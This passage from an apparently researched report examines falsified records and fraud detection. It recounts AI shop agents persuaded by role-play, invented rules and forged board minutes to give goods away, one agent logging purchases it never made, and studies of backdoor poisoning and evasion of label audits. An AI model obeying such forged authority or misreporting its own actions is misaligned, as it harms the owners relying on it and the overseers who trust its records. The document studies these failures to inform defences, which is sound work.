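so nearly every insurer could have seen a case even if manipulation were rare.

The retailers' own counts are lower, but the retailers do not say how many claims they checked. Experts told Modern Retail that fake images are still less common than older tricks, such as altering a return label so that an empty box appears to reach the warehouse.

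### Talking an AI shopkeeper into losses

A customer can also deceive an AI agent through conversation. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, put a language model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers, who were Anthropic employees, in the office chat.

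Anthropic's *Project Vend* reports that employees talked Claudius, the AI agent running an office shop, into giving them numerous discount codes and some free goods, including a tungsten cube. After one employee questioned offering a staff discount when almost every customer was staff, Claudius announced a plan to end the discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. The shop lost money, though its steepest loss came from buying metal cubes and pricing them below cost without doing any research, not from deception.

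Anthropic then moved Claudius to Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. It also let Claudius see what each item had cost, collect payment before ordering, and keep records on customers, and told it to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. A second agent, Seymour Cash, acted as its manager. According to *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic's December report on this phase, weeks with a loss largely disappeared.

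After the manager, Seymour, arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, so customers still got some of these concessions in another form. Seymour approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic attributes the improvement more to the required research than to Seymour, which ran on the same model and had many of the same weaknesses. Employees had also grown tired of asking for deals, so the fall in discounts may partly reflect fewer requests.

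Some tricks still worked. During a vote on the manager's name, one employee claimed without evidence that a whole part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg". The employee later proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir", after a colleague. Claudius then announced that Mihir was the actual chief executive, and the people running the experiment had to step in.

In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal let its newsroom try both versions for three weeks. To Vima carries the account by Journal columnist Joanna Stern. The first version followed its rules while a few people were using it, but began breaking them after nearly 70 journalists joined the chat. One reporter spent hours and more than 140 messages persuading it to act as a Soviet vending machine, and it announced a day of free goods. A colleague then cited an invented company rule and told it to stop charging, and it cut every price to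 zero. It also bought a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, which it gave away. By then it was more than $1,000 in the red.

The second version, with Sonnet 4.5 and Seymour, refused price cuts for a while. Then the reporter who had tried the Soviet story produced a forged document stating that the business existed to bring "fun, joy and excitement" to the newsroom, along with minutes of a board meeting that never took place. According to the minutes, the board had suspended Seymour's powers and all sales for profit. Both agents accepted this and made everything free again.

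The newer version took more work to deceive, but the forgery still took little effort, and the agents seem to have had no independent list of board members to check it against. A minimum price that neither agent could change would have prevented the giveaway even if they accepted the forged documents. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the long conversation had crowded out the agent's original goals. The model also had fewer safeguards than the one Anthropic sells.

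These trials show that determined people can deceive the system, but they don't show how ordinary customers would behave. The journalists were trying to break the system and risked nothing by lying. A real customer might face a fraud charge, but would also have more to gain, because they would keep the PlayStation.

### Sequels in 2026

Andon Labs ran another trial, with an agent called Vendo and about 25 Fortune editors and reporters, before a conference in June 2026. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that an editor used Claude to forge a letter on hotel letterhead that named senior Fortune staff and told Vendo to treat a request as officially approved. Vendo rejected it. This looks like progress, but it was only one letter. Vendo also refused requests for firearms and marijuana, so if the letter asked for something similar, Vendo may have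 refused because of the goods rather than the forgery.

Vendo itself also created false records. When dozens of requests arrived at once, it recorded purchases it had not made, then ordered everything the night before the conference.

Larger AI-run businesses have also lost money, though apparently not because of deception. Andon Market is a San Francisco shop run by an AI agent. The agent runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to Ryan's *Will AI Store Managers Be Better Than Human Ones?* The shop opened with $100,000. Five months later it had $60,000, according to an SFGate article quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). It had few customers, and its revenue was far below the cost of running the AI. The only reported abuse was by an employee, whom the agent dismissed partly for charging snacks to the shop's credit card.

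A Stockholm café run by an AI agent called Mona makes fewer than ten sales on most days, and on many days the AI costs at least as much as the café takes in, according to Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit*. Neither business has enough customers to be a good test of whether newer models resist manipulation.

### Bribes to marketplace employees

Sellers who cannot deceive a system from outside can bribe someone who works on it. In September 2020 a US grand jury indicted six people over bribes to Amazon staff. According to *Six indicted in connection with multi-million dollar scheme to bribe Amazon employees* (U.S. Attorney's Office, 2020), the defendants, most of them consultants to sellers, had paid more than $100,000 to at least ten employees and contractors since 2017.

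The insiders reinstated suspended accounts and products, including supplements with safety complaints and electronics that Amazon had flagged as flammable. They approved baseless appeals that they had helped write. They also suspended competitors' accounts and passed on details of Amazon's algorithms that helped the consultants post large numbers of false negative reviews on rivals' listings. The reinstated sellers and products brought in more than $100 million in sales revenue, before costs, roughly a thousand times the bribes.

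One defendant, Hadis Nuhanovic, sold counterfeit DVDs. Nuhanovic used genuine invoices from insiders as models for forged ones, to convince Amazon that the DVDs were real. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Amazon seller and consultant sentenced to 20 months in prison*, the group also paid to have bad reviews removed, and a false intellectual property complaint got a competitor suspended. After Amazon fired one conspirator, Nuhanovic kept the scheme going by recruiting more employees.

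Five defendants received sentences ranging from probation to 20 months in prison. The sixth, in India, had still not appeared in court when the IRS published *Final two U.S. based defendants in Amazon bribery case sentenced* (2023). As with the falsified factory records, the case documents do not mention an effect on any trained model.

Refund fraud can also involve employees. Amazon accused a group called REKK of getting refunds for customers who kept the goods and charging them 30% to 35% of the price. According to Courthouse News, Amazon claimed that bribed employees approved more than $400,000 in fraudulent returns. The company won a default judgment of $2 million, so nobody contested its evidence at trial. Lithuanian authorities later arrested the operator and seized about €6 million in assets, according to Amazon's *Dismantling the fraud-as-a-service industry*.

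Asking customers to return the goods does not always prevent refund fraud. Amazon's *Exposing the criminal networks behind refund fraud* describes services that send back empty boxes or scan an item as received when nothing has arrived.

### Stricter checks and honest customers

Firms have mostly responded by asking for evidence that is harder to fake. Bogg now asks customers to return suspicious items before it pays. Boll & Branch plans to check purchase histories more closely and may inspect goods at its warehouse before sending a replacement. In China, leading platforms have scaled back "refund-only" policies, which let buyers keep the goods, and the authorities have launched detection tools, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Images Used in E-Commerce Refund Fraud in China* (2026).

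An expert quoted by China Daily (2025) suggests that merchants ask customers for several specific actions as proof. One shoe seller told a customer to cut up the shoes on camera. The customer first sent what looked like an AI-generated video, and destroyed the shoes only when the seller insisted. Destroying the shoes removes the reason to lie, because a dishonest customer can no longer keep a usable pair. But an honest customer has to destroy the evidence before knowing whether the seller will pay.

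Whether a check is worth its cost depends on the price of the goods. Suppose dishonest customers give up when the shop asks for the item back, and each honest return costs the shop $15. If f is the share of false claims, the check saves money when

f × refund > (1 − f) × $15

For checking to be worthwhile, about 3% of claims would have to be false for a $489 duvet set from Boll & Branch, and about 36% for a $27 refund like the one for the crabs. If the trouble a check causes an honest customer is valued at $10, these thresholds rise to about 5% and 48%, so a shop that ignores this trouble will check too many people.

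Shops can limit the burden by checking only suspicious claims, but the burden then falls on particular groups, such as first-time buyers. Sucharita Kodali, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, recommends that retailers share lists of people who repeatedly file fraudulent claims. That could catch more offenders, but a customer listed by mistake at one shop would be flagged at all the others.

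*Chinese Man Sentenced for Using AI-Generated Rotten Fruit Images for E-Commerce Fraud* describes an extreme case in which a man in Hunan used 75 phones and fake pictures of rotten fruit to obtain more than 16,000 yuan (about $2,300), after which shopping platforms temporarily blacklisted the whole county. The account is anonymous and therefore weak evidence.

Fraud may also raise premiums for people who never file a claim. ProgramBusiness' *AI Editing Tools Drive Rise in Insurance Fraud, Verisk Study Finds* reports that 69% of consumers in Verisk's survey expected fraud to raise everyone's premiums, though this too is an expectation and not a measured increase.

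Most of the suspicious claims at Boll & Branch stalled when staff asked for more proof. Such requests can also make honest customers give up, which is harder to see. Some would ignore a request for a video call about a cheap item because they are busy or do not want to show a stranger their bedroom. If the company records every abandoned claim as fraud, its check will look more successful than it is, and a refund model trained on those records will learn to treat a lack of response as a sign of fraud.

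## Tests of detection and auditing

A test that catches most manipulated records can still flag mostly honest ones. Suppose 100 of a company's 10,000 records are manipulated, and its test flags 90% of the manipulated records and 5% of the honest ones. The test flags 90 manipulated records and 495 honest ones, so only about 15% of its 585 alerts are correct.

If p is the manipulated share, d the share of manipulated records the test catches and f the false positive rate, then

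share of alerts that are right = p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Catching every manipulated record would raise the share of alerts that are correct only to 17%. Cutting the false positive rate from 5% to 1% would raise it to 48%. But if only 10 of the 10,000 records were manipulated, fewer than 2% of the original test's alerts would be correct.

An alert is a poor reason to refuse a refund, but it is a good reason to check the record again, because a flagged record is about 15 times as likely to be manipulated as one picked at random. If the company runs a second test with the same error rates on the 585 flagged records, and the two tests make unrelated mistakes, about 106 records fail both and 81 of those are manipulated. The gain would be smaller if both tests looked for the same sign, because they would make many of the same mistakes.

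### Signs of invented numbers

People who fabricate measurements often put them just inside a limit. An investigator can count the reports in a narrow band on the passing side of the limit and compare that count with the number honest measurement would produce, but that number is hard to know.

For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) had engineering colleges check private auditors' readings at factories in Gujarat, India, by repeating the measurements. The limit for particles in boiler smoke was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors reported 73% of factories at between 75% and 100% of that limit, but the colleges found only 19% in that range. Auditors reported 7% of factories over the limit, while the colleges found 59%.

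About three-quarters of the reports in the band were therefore surplus, but the count does not show which ones. Bunching can also be innocent, since a factory may spend just enough on filters to comply, or the regulator may have set the limit where most factories could meet it. The colleges' readings did not cluster below the limit, which ruled out both explanations.

Invented numbers may also vary too little. Suppose repeated strength tests on one grade of steel normally have a standard deviation of 4 units, and a supplier sends 20 results with a standard deviation of 2. If honest results follow a bell curve, fewer than one honest set in 1,000 would be this uniform. The same reasoning applies to failures. If one honest test in 500 fails, the chance of no failures in 5,000 tests is 0.998⁵⁰⁰⁰, or less than one in 20,000. Dabur's five years without a failing microbiological test were worth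 checking this way.

The last digits of precise measurements should be spread about evenly from 0 to 9, whereas people inventing numbers tend to favour some digits. In 500 readings, each digit should appear about 50 times. Suppose 0 and 5 appear 82 times each and the other digits 42 times each. The usual test squares each difference from 50, divides by 50 and adds up the results:

2 × 32²/50 + 8 × 8²/50 = 51.2

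Accurately recorded digits would give a total above 28 in only about 1 in 1,000 sets. But an inspector who reads a dial by eye and rounds to the nearest 5 would produce the same pattern without lying.

Duflo and colleagues tested bunching but not variation or last digits. All these signs depend on someone inventing numbers carelessly. A program that writes inspection records, as at Mitsubishi Electric, could add realistic variation and random last digits with a few lines of code.

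### Training examples that do not fit their labels

A developer who suspects that some training labels are false can check whether each example resembles others with the same label. In *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (October 2026), Dey and Islam tested such audits on 50,000 small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. In one experiment, 1,500 labels were false, but every photograph was genuine. A model trained on this data classified 99.7% of truck photographs as deer when they carried a faint wave pattern, the trigger.

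In the audit that worked best, a program turns each photograph into a list of numbers describing its content. It averages the lists for each label to represent a typical truck, a typical deer and so on. It then scores each photograph by how much closer its list is to another label's average than to its own label's average. The developer deletes the photographs with the highest scores and trains the model on the rest.

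The result depends heavily on which model produces the lists of numbers. Many older audits use a model trained on the suspect labels, which has already learned to treat the false ones as correct. In a test with dog photographs labelled as cats, a check of each photograph's nearest neighbours used lists from such a model and ranked a false label as more suspicious than a true one in only 55% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. With lists from DINOv2, a public image model trained without labels, the same check did so in 97% of pairs.

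An audit also removes good data. For the trucks, Dey and Islam's audit deleted 2,981 photographs and cut the trigger's success rate to 0.2%. SPECTRE, an older method, deleted 10,000 and left the rate at 1%. Dogs and cats look more alike, so their false labels were harder to find. The audit deleted 2,728 of those photographs and left the success rate at 24%, while SPECTRE deleted 10,000 and left it at 51%.

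A better detection score did not always mean a safer model. On the dog and cat photographs, a standard method for finding label errors ranked false labels slightly better overall than Dey and Islam's audit. But when both methods deleted the same number of photographs, the trigger still worked 67% of the time after the standard method and 26% after the audit. The detection score covers the whole ranking, while the developer deletes only the top few per cent. A company buying a screening tool should ask how a model behaves after training on the data the tool keeps.

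### A guarantee that requires clean data

Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025), in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, proved that a sufficiently strong backdoor always leaves a detectable trace. Their test needs training data known to be clean. The developer trains one model on the clean data and another on the suspect data, then uses each model to list the plausible labels for a given image. The test flags the image if the two lists have no label in common.

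Suppose poisoned data have taught a model that a small coloured square means "airliner". Shown a military jet with the square, the clean model accepts only "military jet" and the poisoned model accepts only "airliner", so the lists do not overlap. If the two datasets were independent and both honest, and each list left out the true label with probability ε, the chance of no overlap would be at most

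1 − (1 − ε)²

which is just under 10% when ε is 5%. An attack that regularly produces empty overlaps therefore stands out.

The table shows the results with ε at 5%. The photographs are the public collection that Dey and Islam used, and the other collection consists of German traffic signs.

| Poisoned share of training data | Photographs: trigger works | Photographs: poisoned images missed | Traffic signs: trigger works | Traffic signs: poisoned images missed |
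|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002% | 69% | 48% | 2% | 99.7% |
| 0.01% | 98% | 6.4% | 88% | 27.5% |
| 0.1% | 99.8% | 2.4% | 99.6% | 2.3% |
| 1% | 100% | 1.4% | 100% | 1.7% |

The test wrongly flagged at most 1.6% of clean images in each of these cases. It also worked fairly well on an attack that makes tiny changes to several images so that the model misclassifies a different one. It missed 9% of those cases, with false alarms in 3%.

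The guarantee covers only attacks strong enough to make the clean and poisoned models disagree completely about an image. When the smallest share of the data was poisoned, the trigger worked on 69% of photographs, yet the test missed nearly half of the poisoned photographs. The proof also applies only to data with a fixed set of labels, which excludes demand forecasts and sensor readings. It does not fully cover attackers who add new examples instead of altering existing ones.

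Esfandiari and colleagues tested equal numbers of poisoned and clean images, but poisoned images would be rare in real training data. If 50 images in 50,000 were poisoned and the error rates for photographs stayed the same, the test would catch 49 of them and wrongly flag about 400 clean ones. A factory whose test certificates have been false for 20 years may also have no clean data to start from.

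### False records that look ordinary

Screening tools have missed much of the poisoned data in some experiments, and most of the poisoned records in tests on AI agents. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on image models, found that many classic tools work against a visible patch that an attacker reuses but struggle when the trigger changes from image to image. A reused patch gives the poisoned images a common feature that a tool can look for.

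Outlier detection has a more basic weakness, because a person who falsifies a record usually wants it to look normal. Suppose a supplier's steel averages 500 units in tests, with a standard deviation of 10, and the buyer requires at least 475. The buyer's software flags any result more than three standard deviations from 500. If a bad batch tests at 466, a supplier who reports the true result sets off an alert, but one who reports 492 does not.

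Dey and Islam tested this idea by choosing false labels that would look normal to their own audit. On the dogs and cats, the audit that had previously done best caught only 1.4% of these labels, while the cruder nearest-neighbour check caught 58.5%. The cruder check was also harder to evade, since only 5 false labels could stay below its limit, compared with 579 for the other audit.

False labels are easier to hide when the classes look similar. Under the neighbour check, 265 dog photographs could pass as cats, but no truck photograph could pass as a deer. In a factory, a false "sound" label would probably be easiest to hide on a casting with a faint scratch, where an employee could also most easily explain it as a mistake. Dey and Islam did not test industrial images, and they warn that DINOv2 may represent them less well than everyday photographs.

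### Filters for manipulative listings

A platform can also screen the text that sellers write for AI assistants. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *SCI-Defense*, built a filter that looks for forceful persuasion. A language model reads each listing and gives it a score from 0 to 1 for each of five techniques:

- appeals to authority, such as a pile of expert endorsements
- claims about how many people buy the product
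- pressure to buy quickly
- attacks on rival products
- a story or argument that leads the reader to a verdict

Ordinary facts, such as a single safety certificate or a plain star rating, should score low. The filter flags a listing when its combined score reaches 0.55. If the highest of the five scores is m, and m is at least 0.65, the combined score is at least

0.5 + 0.6 × (m − 0.65)

so a single technique with a score of 0.8 is enough, because it gives 0.59. The platform moves flagged listings to the bottom of the ranking and records the reason, which gives the seller something specific to appeal against. Two smaller checks look for unnatural strings of characters and for text stuffed with search terms.

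Yu and colleagues tested the filter on 1,152 texts that a program had optimised to raise a product or web page in a ranking. One, an invented review of a car hose, described trying several brands, criticised two rivals by name and moved the hose from tenth place to first. The filter caught 96.2% of such reviews and 89.6% of texts written as step-by-step reasoning. It blocked 449 of the 467 texts that had pushed an item into the top three. It wrongly flagged 1.2% of 5,754 honest texts.

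Existing filters did much worse than the new one. A safety filter caught fewer than 0.5% of the texts, because praise for a hose is harmless, and a filter for unnatural language caught 3% to 5%, because the texts were fluent. In a smaller test, cutting every listing to 500 characters blocked as many attacks as the new filter. But the cuts did more harm to honest sellers, who lost 4.5% of their top-three places, while the new filter cost them only 0.6%.

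The filter is designed not to check whether a claim is true. It caught 70% of listings with invented expert quotations, but only 2.7% of those with invented statistics and 2.1% of those that merely sounded certain. It caught under 1% of texts that claimed a product suited every user. It would probably miss a false specification in plain wording, and it might flag an honest seller's listing for its enthusiastic wording.

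It also did worse on web pages, where it caught 50% of the reasoning texts and 77% of the reviews. Sellers' articles on other sites could therefore be harder to screen than their product listings.

At these rates, a shop with 100 manipulative listings among 10,000 would get about 212 alerts, of which 93 would be correct. That is much better than 90 in 585, but more than half of the flagged sellers would still be honest. The result may also overstate the filter's accuracy, because the same model, GPT-4o mini, wrote the manipulative texts and scored them, and the program that optimised the texts did not optimise them to evade the filter. One author is affiliated with TopCited.ai, which already uses the filter.

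### Checking where a record came from

A recipient can use a digital signature to check a record's origin instead of judging whether the record looks true. The measuring device uses a secret key to calculate a code from each record, and the recipient checks the code with a matching public key. If somebody later changes 466 to 492 in the record, the check fails.

Signatures would have made it much harder for employees at Sapa Profiles to change failing test results, but would not have stopped them from running the tests improperly. Similarly, a signature on a photograph shows which camera took it, but not whether the camera was pointing at a screen.

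Digital photographs usually carry *metadata*, such as the time, the place and the type of camera, which an insurer can compare with the customer's account of an accident. Gaweda, van Es and colleagues (2025) found in *Accidents that never happened* that metadata can help expose fake photographs, but that fraudsters can easily get around the check. A screenshot, for example, has its own metadata and none of the original's. Honest customers also send screenshots, so missing metadata is weak evidence of fraud.

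The same study tested whether people could recognise photographs of cars with damage added by AI. They were right about half the time, and experienced professionals did no better than chance. Off-the-shelf detection software gave mixed results, and advanced forensic tools often performed poorly. Many online tools also require the insurer to upload customers' data, which raises privacy problems. Milliman, the consulting firm that ran the study, advises insurers and so has a commercial interest in the problem, but the results do not favour any detection product.

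People and software may still do better together. Niels van der Laan, a partner at Milliman, told the Dutch Association of Insurers that each notices signs the other misses. In one fake photograph of a broken car mirror, a reflection showed the mirror intact. A person can see this fairly easily, but software may not. But a reviewer who is right only half the time adds nothing to the software's result, so reviewers would have to learn which signs they are good at spotting.

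Asking for more evidence makes forgery harder. Debevoise recommends that insurers ask for several photographs from different angles, which a forger then has to keep consistent. The buyer who faked the dead crabs failed to keep the evidence consistent.

Insurers can use an independent sensor instead of relying on the customer's evidence. *A new wave of vehicle insurance fraud fueled by generative AI* proposes UVeye, a commercial system that scans the vehicle and protects the scan with an encrypted digital fingerprint. An insurer with a scan from before the accident could also see which scratches were already there. Scanning suits cars better than cheap household goods.

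| Method | What it needs | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bunching, variation and digits | Many numbers from one source, and a good idea of what honest ones look like | Careless invention across a group of records | Realistic invented numbers; which particular record is false |
| Audit of training labels | A model that has not learned from the suspect labels | Labels that clash with similar examples | False labels on borderline cases |
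| Comparison with clean data | Data known to be clean, and two trained models | Strong backdoors | Weak effects; false forecasts and sensor readings |
| Listing filter | A language model to read every listing | Forceful sales arguments and invented experts | False specifications, invented statistics, inflated relevance |
| Signatures and metadata | Devices with protected keys, or original image files | Changes made after the recording | A real recording of the wrong thing |
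| Independent measurement | Access to the object before it changes, and money | False readings, however ordinary they look | Anything nobody measures again |

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

In a randomised trial with Gujarat's pollution regulator, Duflo and colleagues measured how often auditors lied and also changed the auditors' incentives to lie.

Since 1996, factories in Gujarat with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly audit. The factory chose and paid the auditor, who visited three times a year to measure pollutants in its wastewater and smoke. Before the trial, auditors and factories said a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (about $200 to $300). Factories reported paying 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost around 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

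The trial covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. About half, chosen at random, kept the old system. The researchers changed four things for the others:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors from a central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees (about $900) in the first year.
- They had engineering colleges recheck a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
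- In the second year, they paid for accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked some factories under the old system and found that 56% of readings met the legal limits. The auditors had reported 29 percentage points more. Under the new system, this excess was 23 points smaller, a fall of about 80%. Some false reporting remained, as auditors still placed 39% of particle readings just below the limit, where the colleges found 14%.

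Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading met the limit when it worked under the new system, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

Factories under the new system then polluted less. About six months after the last audits, the researchers surveyed emissions at factories in both groups, whether or not they had filed a report. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than under the old system. Water pollution was 0.30 lower, while the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty factories under the old system account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the overall reduction shrank to 0.11, though they had reason to think the extreme readings were genuine.

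The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the cuts came from the worst polluters. This fits the way the regulator punished violations, which gave the dirtiest factories the most reason to fear accurate reports. When its inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened the factory with closure or cut off its power or water in over 70% of cases. For readings less than 1.5 times the limit, it did so in under 10%.

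Duflo and colleagues tested the changes only as a package, so the trial cannot show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests the pay mattered, but something else could have changed at the same time. They tentatively put the cost at about $1,300 per factory and the benefit at $7,300, and warn that the effect could fade if the colleges began to collude with the auditors.

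### Why paying for honesty can beat detecting lies

Random rechecks are an inefficient way to find manipulated records. If a company rechecked a random 20% of its 10,000 records, it would make 2,000 checks and find about 20 of the 100 manipulated ones. If it instead checked only the 585 records flagged by the test, it would find 90.

But rechecks can stop people from falsifying records in the first place. Suppose a supplier gains $2,000 by passing off a bad batch, and each batch has a 20% chance of a reliable recheck. If a false record costs the supplier a penalty when the recheck exposes it, lying loses money on average whenever

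0.2 × penalty > $2,000

or when the penalty is more than $10,000. This holds whether one supplier in a hundred lies or half of them do, so the base rate no longer matters. Making the false result look ordinary does not help either, because the company picks batches at random and not by how suspicious they look.

The penalty for false reports can be the loss of future work. In Gujarat, measuring properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more per audit than inventing the numbers, but the gap between the highest and lowest accuracy pay was only 17,500 rupees, so accuracy pay alone would not have made proper measurement worthwhile. Auditors probably also expected to lose assignments, or even their licence, if the rechecks exposed them. Under the old system, by contrast, an auditor who reported the truth could lose the client.

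Measurements can differ even when no one cheats, so punishing every mismatch would hurt honest people. The Gujarat scheme reduced this risk by averaging the differences over several pollutants and by adjusting an auditor's pay instead of withholding it.

The same principle underlies estimators such as the median, under which nobody gains by misreporting. Chip equipment makers applied it too, and customers who cancelled too many orders could expect late deliveries. A buyer of metal could apply it by choosing a testing laboratory at random and paying it directly, instead of relying on the supplier's own tests. An AI developer could recheck a random share of its contractors' labels and pay more for accurate work, provided it has a reliable way to determine the right labels.
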